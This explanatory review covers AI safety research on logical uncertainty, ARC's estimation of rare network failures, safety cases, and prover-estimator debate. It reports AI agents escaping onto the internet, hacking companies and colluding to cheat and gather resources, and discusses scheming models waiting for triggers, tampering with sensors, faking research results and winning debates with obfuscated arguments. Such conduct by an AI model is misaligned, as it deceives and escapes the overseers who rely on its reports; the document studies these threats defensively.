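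Turing's example does support the theory of logical uncertainty in one respect. He proved that no program can solve certain problems, and his proof applied to every computer later built, without approximation. The proof that no program can be coherent over Peano arithmetic is just as general, so it applies to neural networks too. The positive results don't carry over so easily, because they hold only in the limit.

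### Training AI to reason as people do

Dewey's preferred alternative drew heavily on Christiano's work. Developers would train an AI directly to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then require a series of steps that people had each endorsed. The AI could also learn people's rules of thumb and sanity checks, and learn to consult them in unfamiliar situations. Christiano argued that even a vague understanding of what people want is enough for an AI to know that they don't want to be killed, so it would not need a perfect one. He also argued that an AI that starts out roughly right will improve by asking its users what to do.

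The argument is weaker for long chains of reasoning. If each step independently has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that reviewers miss, a 100-step argument has about a 13% chance of containing no missed flaws. Dewey acknowledged that some parts of HRAD, possibly including logical uncertainty, might be necessary to make such training reliable, though he thought this unlikely.

Dewey also expected that if the lack of a basic theory was dangerous, some informative failures would probably appear in earlier and weaker systems, where alignment researchers could notice the connection. Serious failures have now appeared. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that got out of OpenAI's systems onto the internet in 2026 and hacked other companies, and groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These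 incidents are evidence that current training methods do not reliably produce safe behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that the lack of a theory of logical uncertainty is dangerous, because the agents seem to have pursued the wrong aims rather than misjudged unproved claims.

### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI itself moved on to other work, though its posts don't support the common simplification that it declared agent foundations a failure. In 2017 it announced that it would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. The new projects depended much more on hands-on programming. *2018 Update* (2018) describes their purpose as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think coherently about a subject that used to be baffling, as mathematicians eventually did with infinity. MIRI also decided to keep new results private by default, so outsiders could not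 judge most of this work.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the new research directions begun in 2017. Soares wrote that they had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep MIRI's main efforts there. His judgement did not cover logical induction. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for more promising plans.

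In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public outreach. Bensinger and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Problem*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding, and think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it. Someone who holds this view can still believe that safe AI needs a theory of reasoning, if they think the theory will come too late. MIRI's history is therefore poor evidence about whether the theory is needed, but better evidence about how soon to expect one, since the people who had argued hardest for this research stopped prioritizing it.

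### Safety cases and the missing practical method

By 2026 the dispute had moved to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Some people in the AI industry want regulators or auditors to require one before a company may deploy a new model. This makes the dispute practical, because a company would have to explain why its evidence justifies confidence in how a model will behave.

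In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Long, a doctoral student in the safety assurance group at the University of York, argues that nobody knows how to apply the usual methods of safety engineering to highly capable AI. Engineers normally start by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for things they cannot control. They then define the conditions in which the system is meant to operate and argue that it is safe under those conditions. Long claims that with advanced AI, these steps immediately raise the scientific problems that agent foundations studies.

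This is plausible because an AI system's boundary can be hard to define. A car's braking system has a fixed set of parts, but an AI agent may write new programs, rent servers and instruct other agents, and it isn't obvious which of these belong to the system. An agent can also change the conditions in which it operates, so its designers cannot simply list them in advance.

Long's argument supports agent foundations in general better than it supports a theory of logical uncertainty. A safety case has to justify confidence in a particular system over a particular period, so it would need a bound on the chance of error after a stated amount of computation. Logical induction does not give such a bound.

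Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, agrees that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. But Westover's conclusion is about policy. Safety cases would rest on unprincipled judgements made under strong commercial pressure, and could give official approval to dangerous models. Developers' lack of a theory doesn't show which theory would help, or that anyone can produce it in time.

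The UK AI Security Institute has tried to make safety cases work without first settling what ideal reasoning is. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the institute's alignment team breaks a broad claim of safety into smaller problems that different researchers can work on in parallel, using both proofs and experiments. The institute also asks for theory that is closer to engineering practice, such as an explanation of whether the noise from training on small batches of data is essential to how networks learn or merely a computational convenience. An answer would help researchers understand the networks people train now, though perhaps not how a far more capable AI would reason.

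Some people who find the concepts of agent foundations useful share these doubts about what the concepts can achieve. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* uses ideas about agents that are part of the world they reason about to analyse systems built on language models. Its author is unconvinced that anyone can give strong assurances about a system not designed for formal verification, or do so before advanced AI is widely used.

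The researcher who made the argument about the neuroscientist concedes that agent foundations has so far produced no practical ideas for AI safety. They still consider it essential, because interpretability research and training on human feedback have not proved robust either, and users can still trick current models into ignoring their safety training. But they doubt that logical uncertainty is the right part of the field to work on directly, because a general solution might be about as hard as the major open problems of computational complexity theory. They would rather have a "chemistry of deep learning", which would let developers predict what a given training process produces, and a theory of how to combine the resulting networks into a safe agent.

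## Estimating a neural network's behaviour from its weights since 2022

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has come closest to applying theories of logical uncertainty to neural networks. ARC wants to calculate from a network's weights how often the network will fail on a given range of inputs, even when failures are too rare to appear in a random sample. MIRI also studied how to estimate what known facts already determine, but ARC studies this problem in the kind of system that developers build.

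### Estimates that arguments can revise

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, begins with a habit of mathematicians, who estimate how often two things are both true by multiplying the two frequencies, unless they know of a connection. If someone then points one out, they correct the estimate.

Twin primes are a good example. About one in 13.8 numbers near a million is prime, so if n and n + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But a prime of this size is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to 1.05%. When n is prime, n + 2 is also a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third, which lowers the estimate to 0.79%. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and the other primes bring it to about 0.69%, close to the frequency found by counting. None of these steps is a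 proof, and a further argument could always change the estimate.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a program that reasons this way, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments, and returns a best guess of the quantity in light of those arguments. They propose conditions the program should meet, for example that its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the parts, and report that no known candidate meets all of them. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

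The three researchers treat logical induction as related work with a different task. A logical inductor assigns its own probability to every logical sentence and uses past results to adjust how much weight it gives to different prediction methods. A heuristic estimator is more like a proof checker, because someone else finds the argument and the estimator calculates what follows from it.

Suppose a function of 20 bits has output 1 on all hundred inputs tried so far, nobody knows why, and the only available argument suggests an average of 0. A logical inductor can learn from this to expect more 1s. According to *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the estimated average should be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until someone supplies a reason why the untested inputs should resemble the tested ones. ARC is worried about a model that behaves well in tests because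 it recognises them, since such a model's test record is a bad guide to what it will do elsewhere. For an ordinary function, though, the estimate seems perverse.

The two approaches still share an idea of probability. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer describes it as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. Such a gambler would give the trillionth digit of pi a 50% chance of being even.

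### Following correlations through a circuit

Suppose a circuit takes three independent random bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It computes A, which is "x₁ and x₂", and B, which is "x₂ and x₃", then outputs "A and B". The output is 1 only when all three bits are 1, so its true average is 1/8. An estimator that tracks only averages gives A and B an average of 1/4 each and multiplies them to get 1/16. As ARC points out, this misses the correlation between A and B, which both use x₂.

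Cumulant propagation, a method from the 2022 paper, keeps track of such correlations. The first-order cumulants of a set of quantities are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure connections among three or more quantities that no pair of them reveals. For this circuit, where "and" is the same as multiplication, the method works as follows:

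1. Each bit has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4, and the bits have no covariance.
2. A and B each have mean 1/4. Their covariance comes entirely from x₂, and equals the mean of x₁ times the mean of x₃ times the variance of x₂, or 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16.
3. The mean of the output is the mean of A times the mean of B, plus their covariance, or 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

The result is exact and does not require running the circuit. Larger systems have too many cumulants to track. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,896 variances and covariances, and over 2.8 million third-order cumulants. A practical estimator drops all cumulants above some order, which amounts to assuming that more complicated dependencies among the neurons do not exist.

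That presumption can be wrong. Suppose x₃ now equals 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ differ. Any two of the bits are still independent, so an estimator that stops at covariances gives a probability of 1/8 that all three are 1. The true probability is 0. The third-order cumulant of the three bits is −1/8, and adding it to the estimate gives the correct value.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC's interest in such estimates comes from a simple plan for making a model safe. Developers build a detector that labels outputs as catastrophic or not. They then search for the kinds of input on which the model is most likely to cause a catastrophe, and train the model to reduce that probability. Even with a perfect detector, the plan requires estimating this probability, which random sampling cannot do if catastrophes are rare enough.

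Suppose, in ARC's example, that the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ random runs, or about 32,000 years at a million runs a second. Estimating the three conditions separately would take only about three million runs, or three seconds at the same rate.

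A hidden correlation can make this estimate far too low. Suppose one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three conditions true. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. But each condition's probability rises by only about 0.1%, which is too little to notice in three million runs, and those runs have only a 0.3% chance of including the trigger.

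The presumption of independence is useful for safety only if someone can find the dependencies that matter by examining the network. In this case, the covariance between any two of the conditions would be about 10⁻⁹, and an estimator that calculated it correctly from the weights would detect the problem without an example of the trigger.

### The matching sampling principle

By 2025 ARC had a standard for judging its estimators. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that whatever random sampling can estimate, some mechanistic estimator can estimate at least as well for the same effort. ARC's fuller version concerns a network with weights θ and a tolerance ε. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every θ an explanation of the network's structure no longer than θ itself, up to a constant factor, such that:

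- The estimator takes no more time than running the network about 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

Sampling already meets the first two conditions. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 random runs give a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation. The explanation could also meet these conditions trivially by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, called the context, that the explanation cannot be tailored to, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts.

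The argument for the principle is that sampling can detect only real structure, which an explanation can describe. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If it is too large to be chance, it must have a cause. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can describe this reuse. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then identify those bits, and the estimator can check all the combinations.

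In the second case, an estimator with time to check only 512 combinations would do little better than sampling, so ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have much structure it can exploit.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure. Winer's rule is that it must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, whether of the whole model or of any part. For example, take the function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose someone wants its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, and the values for 1,000 of them add up to −40. A sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates −0.04. Winer's mechanistic estimator presumes that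 the values are unrelated and average zero, so it divides by 2³⁰ and gets about −0.00000004. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the average over the first N numbers shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N, which would make the second estimate much better.

The principle depends on the idea that striking facts have reasons. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture states one version of this idea precisely, for reversible circuits, which take 3n bits as input and give a different 3n-bit output for every input. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should turn about a thousand of them into outputs that also end in ten zeros. It would be an astonishing coincidence if a random circuit did this for none of them. The conjecture is that, for any n, every circuit with no such inputs has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that the same program rejects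 at least 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it is given.

The conjecture is weaker than the claim that every such circuit has a short proof, because the explanation doesn't have to be a proof. If the conjecture is false, some systems have extraordinary properties for no reason that anyone could write down and check, and analysing their structure would not reveal those properties. Neural networks may be another place to test the idea. The outputs of wide random networks are nearly independent when their activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies, averages zero on normally distributed inputs.

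### Rare outputs of small transformers

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare events in trained language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). The methods had to estimate how often small transformers with one, two and four layers would rank a particular unlikely word fragment first on random inputs of a specified kind. Wu and Hilton used about four billion runs to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs. At that limit, plain sampling has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of producing a one-in-a-billion output even once.

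The structural methods, called activation extrapolation, fit a probability distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extend it to rare ones. One of them splits each activation into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then pair every first part with every second part, so 65,000 runs give about four billion combinations. The competing methods use importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples them more often and corrects for the oversampling.

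Importance sampling performed best, though both kinds of method beat plain sampling. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* also reports that white-box methods, which use the model's internals, beat plain sampling. It then describes the team's later move to simpler networks with random weights.

The result shows that estimates can cover outputs far too rare to appear in a sample, even for trained language models. But the best-performing method works only if its search can find inputs that lead towards the rare output. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a long password, no such inputs exist to guide the search. Wu and Hilton concluded that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour would need new methods.

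### Wide random networks

ARC's strongest result so far is about untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a given multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights, over normally distributed inputs. Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function. The paper's default is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

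The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and works forward one layer at a time. It calculates directly how a weighted sum changes the cumulants, and it approximates the activation function with a polynomial. If a neuron's weighted sum has a standard normal distribution, for example, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 runs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.001. The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track, and a higher K takes more computation.

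Wu and colleagues prove that the method beats sampling on wide enough networks. For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε², where n is the width. Their best algorithm takes time of order n/ε² if ε² is no larger than order 1/n². Sampling is slower by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The theorem gives no width at which the advantage begins, and the constants get worse with depth.

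They therefore tested ReLU networks with widths of up to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, using five random networks for each setting and about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. At width 256, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with 4. With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method was often slower than sampling because ARC had not optimised the code.

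The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeded 3, and gave their algorithm about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million, which that many samples would almost certainly miss. It still beat the other methods until the events were nearly 100 times rarer than that.

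Developers can also use the estimates to guide training, because they can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the estimates. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without running either on any input. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They hope such training could one day teach a model to avoid a disaster that never occurs in its training data.

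The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, so ARC hopes to begin with a good estimate for the random network and update it after each step of training, though it expects the updates to be much harder.

### Random products

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also looked for methods that work outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems of estimating the average of a product of many random factors. One example is the probability that a random point lies on the chosen side of each of k random planes through the origin. Presuming independence gives 1/2ᵏ, but the true probability depends on the angles between the planes. For two planes whose perpendiculars towards the chosen sides are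 60 degrees apart, it is 1/3, not 1/4.

ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step to keep the calculation manageable. The distribution of the remaining factors is known, so the method can keep the information most likely to affect the final answer. The same approach estimates the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula made of three-part clauses. On both problems it roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. It does worse on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, a sum of products that resembles the determinant. These results make the principle more plausible for random problems with a lot of symmetry, but none of them addresses learned structure.

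### A public contest on deeper networks

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve on ARC's estimation methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that these methods break down as networks get deeper, but ARC was "very confident" that they could be significantly improved. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, within a limit on computation, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

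The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* announced a next round with 32 layers. At that depth, sampling and related methods dominated the entries whose designs are public. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), an unofficial survey that a participant wrote with help from a language model, concludes that cumulant propagation was not competitive by itself. In versions that track only means and covariances, more computation did not lower the error below about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The gain from ARC's third-order version fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where it also became unstable. Each layer adds a small error to the estimated means, and later layers do not shrink it.

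One successful alternative came from the contestant skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. The method runs the network on 66,048 fixed input directions, spread very evenly. Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so the method can account for input length exactly and only needs to average over directions.

| Phase 1 entry (public networks) | Score, in units of 10⁻⁷ (lower is better) |
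|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard's fixed directions | 1.55 |
| Team Puffi's fixed directions with a mechanistic correction | 0.91 |
| Leading entry after the final rescoring, method unpublished | 0.18 |

Team Puffi's entry suggests that mechanistic estimates can help correct the error from using a limited set of directions. It propagated cumulants through the early layers, where they are still accurate, and used them to make the correction. According to the census, this reduced the error by 17.6%.

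Nobody has explained the leading entry, so it might or might not be mechanistic. The organisers removed two better scores from the leaderboard. AIcrowd reserved the main prizes for a later round and a new test on unseen networks, with results due on October 1, 2026. The public evidence from Phase 1 has not confirmed ARC's expectation about the best algorithms at this depth. This does not contradict the theorem, which is about fixed depth and growing width. A participant's measurements in the census agree with the theorem, since the depth at which a simple analytic method fell behind sampling rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

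The contest also shows why a definition of "mechanistic" matters. The fixed directions involve no random sampling, so the method passes the rough test that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests in its 2025 post. But it breaks Winer's rule because it assumes that the network responds to untried directions as it does to the ones already tried. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) leave it to ARC to judge what counts as mechanistic, and favour new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling. This makes sense if ARC wants methods that might extend to trained networks, but outsiders cannot test the matching sampling principle properly until they know which algorithms count as mechanistic.

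### What trained networks would require

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations are close to normally distributed, so the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order connections important, as in the example of the three bits. The estimator can't track every high-order connection because there are far too many, so ARC expects it to need advice about which ones matter.

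Nobody knows in general what such advice should look like. ARC's best guess is that it should be a compressed description of how the network came to be. Winer uses the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. That description is very short, but recovering the weights from it requires repeating the training, so the advice might also need to include longer descriptions that take less time to use.

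ARC wants to build the advice during training because finding it afterwards may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, studying them would not help, but an observer who had watched the structure form could still have a record of it. A version of the principle in ARC's 2025 post requires that finding the explanation take no more time than training, up to a constant factor. If the two took equally long, this safety work would double the computation needed to train a network.

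ARC has made only partial progress on the simplest trained case, a network with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final layer's weights. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving learned structure.

Other researchers have also had trouble explaining whole networks. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms. ARC's explanations have to be complete, but people don't have to understand them. They can be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use them. This removes one difficulty, but ARC still has to find the explanations.

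### Matolcsi's obstacles

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from late 2023 to early 2025, later described three obstacles to its plans in a series of posts that ARC recommended to its readers.

The first problem is that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and an explanation of the model has to take this fact about the world as given. A method that can't distinguish such facts from behaviour that needs explaining may waste effort on the facts, or treat a dangerous behaviour as one of them. ARC has mostly avoided the problem by studying small networks on formally defined tasks. For real data, Winer proposes learning about the world from samples and reserving mechanistic analysis for the model, because training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped nature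 to do so. This distinction is sensible but is becoming harder to apply as models process more text that other models wrote.

Matolcsi's second obstacle concerns mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's proposal for catching outputs that look good for the wrong reason. For example, a security camera might show a diamond safely in its vault because an AI has tampered with the camera. The detector would have to distinguish such tampering from an honest response to a new situation, since both are unusual. And if a model was deceptive throughout training, deception would be the usual reason for its good behaviour, so the detector would not flag it. ARC has no solution. Winer reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold.

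The third obstacle is that a scheming model could wait for a signal that its developers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The chance that a random input contains those factors is too small for any useful estimate to detect, though the model might encounter them one day. ARC replies that developers should be able to describe distributions of inputs that nobody can sample from, including inputs with the correct factors, and train the model against those. Winer adds that if the advice grows along with the model's knowledge, the estimator will have every fact that the model could use in its plans. Matolcsi doubts that the target is clear even then, because the probability implicit in the model's training may differ from the one the model would give. ARC has described what a solution should do but has no algorithm that does it.

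ARC's researchers accept that the three obstacles are real. Hilton agrees that the programme is daunting, while Christiano expects it to overcome all of them. Matolcsi thinks the full plan has almost no chance of success, and reports that ARC's researchers usually gave its ambitious version a 10 to 20% chance. Winer suggests testing whether ARC can fully solve some small problem with learned structure, which could happen much sooner. Winer would consider success a "huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag".

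## Human oversight of claims too long to check, since 2018

ARC hopes to predict what a network will do from its weights. Other researchers want people to supervise an AI by judging its answers, even when the reasoning is too long for anyone to check. Suppose an AI rewrites a bank's payment software and claims that no sequence of transactions can make the bank lose money. The code determines whether this is true, but nobody can trace every possible sequence through it, so the reviewer faces logical uncertainty. The reviewer must also consider that the AI may have chosen its argument to be convincing rather than correct. Supervising systems that can do more than their supervisors is a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

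### Debate between two AIs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI look for the flaws. Two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

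A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long, because the agents follow only one disputed line of it. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). The first agent gives a total for the whole range and another for the lower half, which together fix the total for the upper half. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to that half. The first agent then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until, after 40 halvings, one number remains and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

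Irving and colleagues prove that if both agents in a debate play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. They offer the result as an analogy, and say that experiments must show how well debate works with human judges. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating agents chose which pixels to reveal.

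### One error in 1,000 steps

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent can point to the half with the wrong count only because it knows the right counts. An agent with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments on debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from Barnes about a number that is the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest agent can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that no range contains one. Its opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false. To say which, the opponent would have to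 find a factor, and RSA encryption is secure only if that is infeasible.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is wrong. Neither agent can find the error, though a person who looked at that step would recognise it. The opponent can only challenge a step at random, so the dishonest agent wins 99.9% of the time. The chance of catching the error rises only in proportion to the number of steps checked at random, so checking ten gives a 1% chance and a 95% chance requires checking 950.

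A spot check that finds no errors also gives the judge almost no evidence that an argument is sound. If half of all 1,000-step arguments are sound and half contain one error, finding no mistake in ten steps raises the probability that a given argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%. Spot checks work against careless arguments, because if 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, ten checks would find at least one of them about 65% of the time. But a single wrong step is enough to support a false conclusion. The judge cannot just believe an opponent who claims that an error exists, because a dishonest opponent could say that about a sound argument.

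*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest agent needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. This avoids obfuscation, but the agents no longer narrow the debate to one disputed part, so they have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. For the bank's software, they would need to document how and why every piece of code works.

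### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the zooming in but gives the agents different jobs. A prover answers the question and splits its claim into parts. An estimator never has to find an error and only states probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability agrees with its answer.
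2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from those probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. The prover wins or loses the difference between the result (1 or 0) and the estimator's earlier probability, depending on which way it bet. The estimator's payoff is the opposite.
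5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the agents repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim for higher stakes.
6. Once the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges one of them, and this judgement settles the last bet.

The bets force the estimator to be consistent. If it gives a claim a probability of 30% and then gives the subclaims probabilities that imply 90%, a prover that bet "too low" gains 0.6 on average. The final judgement stops the estimator from giving probabilities that are consistent with each other but wrong.

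In the 1,000-step example, the estimator can detect that there is an error but not locate it, so it gives the whole argument probability 0. The prover splits the argument into ten parts of 100 steps. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true, with exactly one part false, so the implied probability for the whole is still 0. The prover picks one part and splits it into groups of ten steps, then splits one group into single steps. The estimator gives each group 99% and each step 99.9%. If the prover bets that this last figure is too low, it has a 99.9% chance of gaining 0.001 and a 0.1% chance of losing 0.999, so its expected gain is zero. To do better, it would need some information about where the error is.

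### The theorem and its stability condition

An estimator could try to defeat a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε on each subclaim guarantees an error probability of at most ρε on the claim, however the errors are correlated.

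Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails only if at least 100 of the 400 are wrong. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, an average of 4 of the 400 will be wrong, so the chance that at least 100 are wrong is at most 4%. This argument has a ρ of 4. A chain of 100 deductions that must all be right is far more fragile. If exactly one deduction is wrong, and each is equally likely to be that one, then each has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certainly false. The chain's ρ is 100, the highest possible value for a claim with 100 parts.

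Let d be the number of times the debate zooms in, and let the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- **Completeness.** If an honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim and its way of splitting claims is ρ-stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is. The theorem allows for a small share of questions on which these conditions fail.
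- **Soundness.** For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power.

A prover that is right on 60% of the questions can therefore earn only about 60% of the guaranteed honest reward, plus η. Soundness holds even if the prover's splits are unstable and its subclaims are too hard for either agent. When the protocol fails, it rejects sound arguments.

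The stability condition is restrictive. With ten parts per split and three rounds of zooming in, the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/256 if ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Ignoring constants, training needs about ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, which is 64 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Random spot checks would also need about 1,000, so the protocol has no advantage over them for a strict 1,000-step proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims by computer in the Lean language and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

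The estimator also needs "only slightly more compute" than the prover, but this describes how its compute grows rather than the total amount. The bound on the estimator's size contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The proof constructs the estimator using the true answers, which would take exponential time to obtain, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find it. The guarantee covers only average payoffs, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular question.

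The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the new definition.

Even a perfect theorem about debate would support only part of a safety case. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The case for trusting this AI needs four claims: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The prover-estimator theorem bears mainly on the second claim.

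### Indistinguishable probabilities and unexploitable prices

The estimator's probabilities must meet a standard called outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021. A test receives a question, the estimator's probabilities, and an answer that is either the true one or a random draw from those probabilities. The probabilities meet the standard if, for every test in a chosen class, the average score differs by less than δ between the two cases.

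Such a test is much like a trader in logical induction. A trader could buy a bet that pays the test's score, at the price implied by the estimator's probabilities. The trader's average profit would then be the difference between the test's two average scores. So if the probabilities pass every test, no trader using one of these tests can make an average profit of more than δ per question.

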